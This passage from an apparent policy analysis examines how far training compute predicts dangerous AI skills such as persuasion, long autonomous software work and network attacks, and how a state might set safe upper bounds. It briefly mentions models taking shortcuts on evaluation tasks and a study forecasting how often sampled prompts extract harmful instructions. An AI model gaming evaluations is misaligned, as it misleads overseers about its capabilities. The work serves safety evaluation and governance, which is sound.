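The 2025 experiments measured how much models change opinions, but a threshold might instead require a model to be more persuasive than a skilled human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included lay people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes.

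The models had an average effect of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. After coaching that included practice against the model that had beaten them, 43 returning debaters reached 9.7 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the models' average. In an experiment with real money, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

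The model lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages as short and as slowly as theirs. Without those limits, it had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The persuasion threshold therefore seems to depend heavily on volume, and much smaller models can also write quickly. In the 2025 experiments, the small Llama model with reply selection reached about 9 points, roughly the same as the elite debaters, with nearly 700 times less training compute than the declared run. The issues and control groups differed between the studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model far below any existing compute threshold could match an expert persuader.

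These tests come much closer to the danger than a biology quiz does, because they measure changes in real people's opinions. But the conditions were favourable, since the participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had disappeared after about four and a half months. A government worried about an election would also need to know how many people a rival could get into such conversations, and when, neither of which depends on training compute.

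### METR's time horizon

METR measures autonomous work with a time horizon like AISI's, but for software tasks and usually at 50% reliability instead of 80%. It estimates the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's success rates against the logarithm of the time human experts need for each task.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour. Its 50% horizon is four hours, the midpoint between one and 16 hours on a logarithmic scale. The horizon summarises how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, not how long the model can work before it stops.

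From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that this growth must be proportional to the growth of compute. They start from two equations, whose letters are unrelated to those in the loss formula:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A is a multiplier for better methods, so AC is effective compute, and F is an unknown function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast methods improve. E is the compute a developer uses for experiments, and λ and β determine how much progress those experiments produce and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

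The derivation has four steps:

1. The growth rate of the horizon equals γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A), where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute.
2. If E grows steadily, the second equation makes the growth rate of A settle at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's total research compute, C and E both grow at the rate of that total. The horizon then grows at γ(1 + λ/β) times that rate.
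4. The horizon and research compute have both grown at steady rates, so γ must be constant. F is then a power law, and log Y = constant + γ(log A + log C).

On this account, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied the result to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending. They forecast that a model would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its past rate.

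The last equation fits the opening case unusually well because the second state knows both A and C, so it needs only γ and the constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. If the second state had its own model with 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute and a ten-hour horizon, it would predict a horizon of about 21 hours for the declared run.

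That forecast depends on its assumptions. The derivation leaves out researchers, human or artificial, as a limit on progress, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more hardware. Adding researchers to the model changes the result only slightly if past estimates of their contribution hold. The derivation also requires steady trends, but METR's horizon has since grown faster, doubling about every four months since late 2024. Unless research compute accelerated by a similar amount, either γ was not constant or methods improved faster than the second equation allows. The argument also doesn't show that compute caused the growth, because it assumes this and uses the two trends to work out the shape of F.

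The direct evidence comes from only two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained in nearly the same way. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of models, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for how each developer divided compute between model size and the amount of training text. But the researchers inferred most horizons from ordinary benchmark scores. They tested only the Llama models on METR's own tasks, and less carefully than METR normally does. The largest Llama model used about a thirteenth of the declared run's compute.

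The gains also seemed to level off for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grows, the fit improved to 97%. They then forecast that the slowdown in compute would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. They regard their experimental evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

Under the same framework, efficiency grows an estimated 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The second state avoids this uncertainty only because the opening case assumes it knows the rival's efficiency.

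### When the measurement is less certain than the forecast

Even a perfect formula for predicting a model's time horizon would be hard to check. In June 2026, METR published three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust.

The highest value for the horizon is about 24 times the lowest, even though both are for the same model with the same training compute. With γ at 0.45, it would take about a thousand times more effective compute to raise the horizon that much. If γ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, the forecast increase in horizon for a run five times larger than a known one would be between 1.6-fold and 2.6-fold. The second state would therefore be less uncertain about the effect of its rival's extra compute than about the horizon of its own model, which is the starting point for its forecast.

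Long horizons are hard to measure because evaluators need tasks that the best models often fail, and experts need days to complete and time such tasks. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, as in the example above, and the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours. If the model solves 70% of those tasks, its horizon is 37 hours. If it solves 90%, its horizon is 144 hours. If the test has 20 tasks of that length, the two success rates differ by four solved tasks. A few flawed tasks, or a few attempts in which the model found a shortcut, could therefore change the estimate severalfold.

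The time horizon also measures only part of the danger. METR's tasks are self-contained software problems with a clear test of success. A model running a long operation unaided would also have to deal with unclear goals, other people and mistakes that it can't undo. A horizon at 50% reliability is also a poor guide to work in which one failure ends the attempt. Whitfill and colleagues found that if compute grew more slowly, models would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies, a longer delay than at 50%.

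Across biology, persuasion and autonomous work, scores track training compute most closely on the tests that least resemble the dangerous activity. Persuasion tests resemble it most, and on those tests a change in post-training can affect scores more than a hundredfold change in compute does.

| Skill | Link to compute | Scatter at equal compute | Does the test measure the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
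| Biology, knowledge scores | Rank correlation of 0.91 across 21 models | About 41% as wide as the original spread of scores | No, it measures answers to questions |
| Biology, help in the laboratory | Unknown | Unknown, since the effect of access to any model is between 0.74 and 2.62 times | Partly, with novices and a stand-in virus |
| Persuasion | 1.6 points per tenfold increase, but no reliable gain among developers' own models | 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o | Mostly, though with paid volunteers and effects that fade |
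| Autonomous work | Horizon grows 2.8-fold per tenfold increase, on evidence from two model families | Hidden by measurement error, with values from 11.3 to over 270 hours for one model | Partly, on self-contained software tasks |

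## From the central estimate to a safe upper bound

A government that plans for the central estimate of the capability of a rival's model will underestimate it about half the time, so it may prefer to plan for the safe upper bound. Knowing the rival's efficiency exactly narrows the gap between the two levels but doesn't eliminate it.

### The argument in five steps

1. The second state knows exactly how much effective compute its rival used.
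2. Effective compute closely determines the model's general capability.
3. Individual skills scatter around the level that general capability predicts, and some skills have not yet appeared in any tested model.
4. A safe upper bound has to cover the upper end of that scatter for every threshold skill at once.
5. So a gap remains between the central estimate and the safe upper bound, even with no uncertainty about efficiency.

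The conclusion holds if there is any scatter at all, so what matters is the size of the gap.

### One skill, then ten

Suppose we predict from the rival model's general capability that it will complete an unaided network attack in 20% of attempts. This figure and the others in the example are illustrative.

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are the input to the S-shaped curve σ from earlier sections. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% success rate, and log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 mean a 20% success rate.

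Suppose also that models' actual skill follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the predicted level, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds. About two-thirds of models with this general capability would then have a success rate between 12% and 31%. Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the safe upper bound at 5% is

−1.39 + 1.645 × 0.6 = −0.40, and σ(−0.40) = 40%

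The bound is twice the central estimate, although the state has made no error about compute or efficiency.

A treaty would probably list several threshold skills. Suppose there are ten, each with a central estimate of 20%, and their deviations are independent. If the state sets a separate 5% bound for each, the chance that at least one skill exceeds its bound is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. To bring that chance down to 5%, each skill must have a 99.5% chance of staying below its bound, which puts the bound 2.57 standard deviations above the centre:

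−1.39 + 2.57 × 0.6 = 0.15, and σ(0.15) = 54%

The state can use this method without assuming that the skills are independent. If it allows each skill a 0.5% chance of exceeding its bound, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is at most 5%, the sum of the individual chances, and the bound is still 54%. The bound rises slowly as the list grows, and would be 64% for 100 independent skills.

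A scatter of 0.6 is plausible because, near a 20% success rate, it amounts to about 10 percentage points, close to the typical error that Pimpale and colleagues found when they forecast benchmark scores from compute. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a single capability score to 4,605 results from 782 models on 64 benchmarks, and the remaining scatter had a standard deviation of 0.449 in log-odds. With that figure, the bounds would be 34% for one skill and 44% for ten. But those benchmarks helped determine the capability score, so a skill outside the set would probably deviate more.

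### What the margin is worth in compute

To convert the margin into compute, the state needs to know how quickly the skill improves with scale. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.0 to the log-odds, the one-skill margin of 0.99 corresponds to about 10 times the compute, and the ten-skill margin of 1.54 to about 35 times.

Suppose the central estimate reaches 20% at the declared run's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because of these factors, a treaty meant to keep all ten skills at or below 20%, with 95% confidence, would have to limit runs to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the estimated training compute of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

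The factors depend heavily on the slope. Ruan and colleagues' published fits imply a much steeper slope for two-digit multiplication. On that task, Qwen1.5-32B's log-odds are 0.92 higher than Yi-34B's and its Llama-2-equivalent compute is 2.6 times as large, which gives a slope of about 2.2 per tenfold increase in compute.

| Gain in log-odds from ten times more compute | Margin for one skill | Margin for ten skills |
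|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94 times more compute | About 1,200 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 35 times |
| 2.2 | 2.8 times | 5 times |

A steep slope makes the margin look small in compute terms, but it also makes the success rate rise faster with compute. Using five times the compute raises a 20% success rate to 33% at a slope of 1.0 and to 54% at a slope of 2.2.

### Correlated skills and heavier tails

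The ten-skill bound of 54% assumes that each skill deviates from its prediction independently. But a model that writes exploits better than its general score predicts is probably also better than predicted at attacking networks. Correlated skills give the model fewer separate chances to exceed a prediction, so the bound is lower than 54%.

The normal distribution is also an assumption, and it makes very large deviations extremely rare. A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a similar bell shape but heavier tails, so large deviations are more common. The table gives the bounds under each distribution, with a slope of 1.0.

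| How the skills deviate from their predicted levels | Bound for one skill | Bound for ten skills | Ten-skill margin in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 40% | 54% | 35 times |
| Normal, correlation of 0.5 | 40% | 52% | 30 times |
| Normal, correlation of 0.8 | 40% | 49% | 22 times |
| Normal, perfectly correlated | 40% | 40% | 10 times |
| Heavier tails, same spread in the middle, independent | 47% | 80% | About 550 times |
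| Heavier tails, same standard deviation, independent | 38% | 64% | 87 times |

Correlation between the deviations of different skills does little to tighten a joint bound until it is very high, and there is some evidence that it is generally low. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation in scores among a set of frontier models, and that no second component was larger than random data would produce. If nothing else links the scores, the remaining deviations should be close to independent, which is the worst case for a joint bound. Dangerous skills in the same field could still deviate together, but Zhu could not test this because too few models had taken the same benchmarks.

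The figure of 0.6 means something different in each of the last two rows of the table. If it describes the spread of ordinary models, heavier tails raise both bounds. If it is the standard deviation of all models, including the extreme ones, the middle of the distribution must be narrower, so the one-skill bound falls slightly, though the ten-skill bound still rises. A forecaster with few models to study will probably have seen only ordinary ones, so the larger bounds are more relevant.

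A normal curve can underestimate rare extremes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be to get a harmful answer. A normal curve, fitted to all the sampled prompts on a transformed scale, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A method that used only the ten most effective prompts in the sample was too low 34% of the time, though its forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. The study's extremes are prompts rather than skills, but both cases require predicting an extreme that the sample doesn't contain.

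The state's whole model of scatter could also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is, the skill has a 30% chance of exceeding its bound. A bound with a stated risk of 5% then has an actual risk of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. Under the same assumptions, a stricter bound with a stated risk of 0.1% has an actual risk of about 3%, thirty times the stated risk. So past a certain point, a stricter bound adds little safety unless the state also becomes more confident in its model.

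### A skill that no model has shown

The calculation so far requires models that succeed at the task some of the time, because the state has to measure both the scatter and the slope, and it can't measure either if every model has scored zero.

Suppose a state runs its best model on a full network attack 300 times and the model never succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The state can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 1%. With only ten attempts, the bound would be 26%. At the $429 that a typical GPT-6 Astra run cost on AISI's Zero Energy network, 300 attempts would cost about $130,000, which a government can easily afford.

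Such a bound will sometimes be too low. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes simulated workflows in which the exact chance of success was 1 in 70, or 1.43%. None of 256 tries succeeded, which happens about 2.5% of the time at that rate. The 95% upper bound from those tries would have been 1.16%, below the true rate.

A low success rate per attempt also doesn't protect against an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found that when a task has several milestones, how many attempts a record with no successes can cover depends on how much progress is lost when an attempt fails.

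Their example uses a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones in a software task. If each failure sends the model back to the start, these results give 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the model keeps the milestones it has already passed, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. The first case applies to an attacker whom the defenders expel after every mistake, and the second to one who keeps control of each captured machine.

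The two cases can also require very different amounts of testing. To show that the risk over a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, again with four milestones, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures if each one erases all progress and about 16 million if none does.

These results also assume that a model starting from a prepared milestone does at least as well as one that got there by itself, and that there is no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests can't check the first assumption. If successes at different milestones share a cause, multiplying the success rates can understate the risk, as in the 32-step example.

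All of this concerns a model that someone has already tested. In the second state, the question is about a larger model, and the zeros don't show how quickly the skill will improve. The current model's true success rate could be just under 1% or one in a billion, and an observed rate of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so no line fitted to the data has a meaningful slope.

Even if the rate is as high as the bound allows, the possible outcomes vary widely. With a slope of 1.0, a run five times larger would raise a 1% success rate to 2%. But full successes on the Firefox test rose by 5.8 in log-odds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and a gain of that size would raise 1% to 77%. The method of Jones and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it predicts what happens when people send more prompts to the same model, not when a developer trains a larger one.

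The state would have to rely on its judgement about how often skills appear suddenly. If it thinks there is even a 6% chance of a jump like the one on Zero Energy, its safe upper bound at the 5% level is close to 100%, even though its central estimate is still close to zero.

### When efficiency is uncertain as well

In practice the second state would also have to estimate its rival's efficiency. Suppose it has an estimate with a standard error of a factor of 3, which is 0.48 on the log₁₀ scale. With a slope of 1.0, this adds an uncertainty of 0.48 in log-odds. If the error in efficiency is unrelated to the scatter, the two combine as

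total uncertainty = √(scatter² + (slope × log₁₀ factor)²) = √(0.6² + 0.48²) = 0.77

The bound for one skill rises from 40% to 47%. An error in efficiency also moves the forecasts for all ten skills in the same direction, which correlates their errors. The ten-skill bounds below account for this.

| Standard error of the efficiency estimate | Share of variance due to efficiency | Bound for one skill | Bound for ten skills |
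|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% | 54% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 8% | 41% | 55% |
| Factor of 3 | 39% | 47% | 63% |
| Factor of 10 | 74% | 63% | 78% |

For one skill, the two sources of uncertainty are equal when the factor is about 4. Below that, better intelligence about the rival's training methods does little to lower the bound. At a factor of 3, perfect knowledge of those methods would lower the bound from 47% to 40%, while removing the scatter instead would lower it to 35%.

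The point where they are equal depends on the slope. With the steeper slope of 2.2, they are equal at a factor of about 1.9, because an error in effective compute then changes the forecast more. For a skill that no model has shown, the slope is unknown, so this comparison isn't possible.

### How well the premises hold

The thought experiment assumes that the state knows its rival's effective compute. Without this assumption, the gap is larger, as the table shows.

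The evidence that effective compute closely determines general capability is good, but weaker than it first appears. Pimpale and colleagues found that a straight line explained at least 91% of the variation in general capability among frontier models, whether they predicted it from compute or release date. However, they left out every model that an earlier or smaller one had beaten, so the remaining scores can only rise with compute or release date, which makes a good fit more likely.

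A forecast for a larger run also depends on the distances between models on the general scale, which are less reliable than their order. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones worked differently for models of different years, possibly because some models had trained on the questions. Removing those six left the ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but roughly halved the estimated effect of capability on price, which depends on the distances between models. The gap between the central estimate and a safe upper bound also widens if general capability is harder to predict than the premise says.

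The gap depends on there being scatter, and the evidence clearly shows that general capability does not determine every skill exactly. On five benchmarks with published results for each question, Zhu compared a ranking of models based on the individual questions with their general ranking. The median correlation was 0.728, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.098. A general score is almost no help in predicting a skill like that, and a scatter of 0.6 would be far too small.

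Whether one bound should cover all the skills is partly a political decision. If the state would respond to each skill separately, for example by patching its networks against one and stockpiling vaccines against another, it could set separate bounds and accept that a few will fail. If any one skill would be enough to end a treaty or start a crisis, the state needs a joint bound. Neither kind of bound covers a dangerous skill that nobody thought to list.

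### Objections to relying on the bound

A state that wants to know whether it is falling behind a rival overall has good reason to forecast average capability, because economic and military strength depend on many skills together and forecasts of averages are much more accurate. In the example, if the deviations were independent, the average log-odds of the ten skills would have a scatter of only 0.19, and the safe upper bound on that average would correspond to a 25% success rate. But a state whose power grid is vulnerable to a single kind of attack is no safer if the rival's model is worse than expected at the other nine skills. Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best models rather than typical ones for a similar reason, because the best models are the most likely to present new risks.

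Better tests would reduce the measured scatter, because part of it is noise. On a 100-task test, the measured score of a model with a true success rate of 20% varies by about 0.25 in log-odds through luck alone. If the measured scatter is 0.6, the real scatter is then about 0.55, and the one-skill bound falls from 40% to 38%. The correction would be larger for a test with only a few dozen tasks. But no test can remove the real differences between developers who train on different material, and those differences could grow if developers specialise more. The state would also be testing its own models or public ones, so its results wouldn't show how far the rival's model deviates.

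A third objection is that the rival may be worse at elicitation than the state making the forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on software bugs differ by 1.2 in log-odds between simple and better agent software. That is more than the whole one-skill margin and, at a slope of 1.0, equivalent to 16 times more compute. If the state made its forecast with excellent software and the rival has only simple software, the bound is much too high.

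However, the rival could improve its software or copy better software at any time, and a bound that assumes poor software would then no longer be safe. The 20% estimate could also be too low. If it comes from tests with simple software and the rival has the best software, the central estimate should be about 45% and the one-skill bound about 69%.

The last objection is that a worst-case bound may allow almost nothing. With heavier tails, the treaty meant to keep ten skills at or below 20% would have to limit training runs to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what Google used to train PaLM in 2022. No state with a modern AI industry would agree to that. For a skill that no model has shown, even a small chance of a sudden jump puts the bound near 100% at almost any scale.

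The state can choose a less demanding probability. If it accepts a 20% chance that at least one of the ten skills exceeds its bound, the bound falls from 54% to 46% and the margin falls from 35 times more compute to 16 times. It can also estimate the probability of reaching a given level, instead of looking for a level that is very unlikely. In the original example, with normal and independent deviations, each skill has about a 1% chance of reaching a 50% success rate, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 10%. Whether 10% is acceptable depends on how much damage the skill could do and how burdensome the response would be. At that probability, a ban on the run might be too great a burden, while a requirement to test the model before anyone uses it might be justified. Developers already use safety margins similarly to decide when to test their own models.

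## What can narrow the gap

If a state already knows its rival's compute and efficiency, only testing models' skills can bring the safe upper bound closer to the central estimate. The state can test its own models much more easily than its rival's.

### Reference models

The second state could train its own model with the same effective compute as the declared run and test how well it carries out network attacks. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, counting only the chips for the final run. At that price, the model would cost about $350 million, or four times as much if the rival were four times as efficient as the second state.

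If the reference model completes a full attack, the state knows that this much effective compute can be enough, and it should raise its bound accordingly. A failure is weaker evidence because the model may have had poor software or too few tokens, both of which have made large differences in published tests. The state would have to try the best available software, long running times and fine-tuning before it could treat a failure as informative.

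A model's failure on a capability test, however well tested, applies only to models trained with the same recipe. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, two sets of open models that differ only in their training text, using their loss on the same validation text. The V2 models rose above chance on two benchmarks at a higher loss than the V1 models did, so a V1 model could fail a test that a V2 model with the same loss would pass.

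Training several reference models with different recipes would help narrow the gap. If the rival's recipe were a random draw from the same pool as the state's n recipes, its model would have a 1 in n + 1 chance of beating all of them on a given skill. Limiting that chance to 5% for one skill would take 19 reference models, costing about $6.7 billion. Covering ten skills, with a 0.5% chance of error on each, would take 199 models and about $70 billion. The state could save money by pre-training one model and varying only the later training, but it would learn nothing about the effect of different pre-training text.

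A rival that wants a model for network attacks will choose training data and methods that suit that goal. A state trying to predict the rival's capabilities would probably learn more from training one or two models on a lot of code and rewarding them for breaking into simulated networks than from training many general-purpose models, but it would then have to guard those dangerous models.

### Fine-tuning weak models to forecast stronger ones

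Reference models are expensive because the state has to train them at full size. Snell and colleagues looked for an early warning in smaller models that still fail a task completely. They found that fine-tuning on examples of the task lowers the scale at which models start to succeed, and that more examples lower it further. By measuring this shift with different amounts of data, one can estimate the scale at which models would succeed without fine-tuning.

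They first described how a score depends on loss:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss below which scores start to rise. A is how much the score rises for each unit the loss falls below E. (Only L means the same thing here as in the Hoffmann formula.) If B is 25%, E is 2.0 and A is 100 points, a model with a loss of 2.1 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.8 scores 45%.

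A second formula describes how E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

The researchers fitted k, α and c together with A and B, giving more weight to the smallest sets of examples. To forecast the result without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary test prompt.

The researchers tested the method on versions of the OpenLLaMA V1 models saved during training. On four benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model never rose meaningfully above chance, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did so by the end of training. They fitted the formulas only to the smallest model and checked the forecasts against the larger two. The forecast of E was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. They then removed the stronger versions of the small model to see how early the method still worked.

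| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If the second state's largest model had 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, the declared run would be five times larger, slightly beyond the best of these results. An error of 0.1 in loss also matters much more at that scale, because the declared run's loss on the corrected Hoffmann curve is less than 0.05 above the lowest possible value. A forecast that could be wrong by 0.1 would be almost useless for predicting when a skill will appear.

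Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, the APPS programming problems, using Meta's Llama 2 models. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. The method predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Fine-tuning shifted that point here too, but the forecast can't be checked because no larger Llama 2 model exists.

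The researchers point out that OpenAI has forecast abilities across a thousandfold increase in compute when models already showed those abilities to some degree. They also warn that the method may fail for models that have a different architecture or were trained by distillation, and that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills. Network attacks require combining many skills.

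Fine-tuning is useful even without the forecast. If the state's model can carry out an attack after fine-tuning, the state should assume that its rival could fine-tune a similar model to do the same.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Some of the scatter between models comes from how well their developers prepared them for a type of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied this in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 outscored older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. By then, developers had begun to include material such as worked questions and instructions in their pre-training text.

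The researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. The gap between old and new models shrank to half a point on each benchmark. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families, which had seemed to differ greatly in quality, then followed almost the same trend with compute.

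A second experiment suggests that the newer models led mostly because they had learned the format of the test. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, old and new models did equally well when they were scored on the probabilities they gave to each answer. When they had to pick a letter instead, the new models were 11 to 12 points ahead. Giving both groups the same fine-tuning reduced that lead to about one point.

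Preparation also made the relation between compute and scores more regular. The table shows the older models' MMLU scores at four stages of fine-tuning. The last column is the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line fit to the logarithm of compute explains.

| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which scores start to rise | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 63% |
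| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 95% |

The scatter around the line is 61% as wide as the spread of scores without fine-tuning, and 22% as wide after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Fine-tuning also lowered the compute at which the skill began to appear to about one twenty-third of the original amount, so a forecast based on models that haven't been fine-tuned could be far too late. A state could apply the same method to network attacks by fine-tuning its own models and open-weight ones on the same attack exercises, then plotting their success against training compute. This would give a tighter forecast of what a well-prepared model can do, and a rival's attack model would presumably be well prepared.

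However, preparation can't easily replace knowledge that a model never acquired. The filtered models of Rathi and Radford still scored near chance on medical questions after they were trained to answer questions. Preparation also needs plenty of practice material, and it has been shown to work only on tests with short answers.

### The intervals between developers' tests

Developers have used growth in effective compute to decide when to test a model again. Anthropic's original policy required a test after every fourfold increase, including during a training run, and every three months to monitor fine-tuning. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, the 2024 version relaxed this to a full assessment after six months or a more than fourfold increase, and committed Anthropic only to checking "routinely" whether a model had passed either threshold. OpenAI's earlier framework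 used a twofold increase.

How much a skill can improve within such an interval depends on its slope. With the slope of 1.0 from the last section's example, a fourfold increase in compute raises a 20% success rate to 31%, and a twofold increase raises it to 25%. With a steeper slope of 2.2, the figures are 48% and 33%. These intervals look reasonable for a skill that improves steadily. For a skill that no model has shown, the results of Snell and colleagues provide a rough check, though they appeared after Anthropic had chosen its interval. A developer who ran fine-tuning tests once per fourfold increase in compute might have had no warning on two of the four benchmarks.

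Anthropic had called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. In a comment on the same commentary, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team publicly defended the company's approach, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the models were far enough from the thresholds for the risk of crossing them to remain low. That judgement may well have been right at the time, but the argument weakens as models approach a threshold.

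Heim and Koessler suggest a different margin, with a clearer basis in measurements. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute, and propose that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for such improvements in the future. But those estimates date from 2023, before reasoning training, and the later gain in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o was equivalent to about 160 times more compute.

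A developer tests its own model repeatedly, so its factor only has to cover the growth in the model's skills between two tests. An outside state can't simply use the developer's interval, because it also has to allow for the difference between its rival's model and the models it has tested. That difference is why the state's margin for a single skill was a factor of 10 in the last section's example.

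More recent policies put less weight on fixed intervals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, defines its thresholds by what AI systems can do, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. It asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe, and says Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. The policy still uses effective compute to measure the pace of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, an 81-fold increase in a year counts as double the normal rate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

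OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had paused some work after assessing the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Evidence about the model's skill prompted that pause, and an outside state would not have had that evidence.

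### Compute as a reason to look more closely

Training compute can be useful to regulators even if it predicts individual skills poorly. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" for risk but recommend it as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out the models that need attention, then use tests to decide which safeguards are necessary. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome its consequences should be, and the easier to reverse.

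The EU's AI Act largely follows this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can classify models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

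President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a study from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a California bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold. The governor vetoed that bill, but California has since passed SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶.

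The declared run is 50 times above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and five times above the American figure. In the last section's example, a state needed a margin of 35 times to be 95% confident about ten skills at once, so the EU's threshold would trigger an inspection before any of the ten was likely to exceed a 20% success rate. With heavier tails, the state needed a margin of about 550 times, and the EU's threshold would be too high. A low threshold is much easier to accept as a trigger for testing than as a ban, because the developer of a harmless model loses only the time and money spent on a test.

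Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) disputes that compute is a good filter. Cohere develops language models and would be subject to such rules if it trained large enough ones. It argues that capability depends on much more than compute, and risk depends on much more than capability. Its examples include Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

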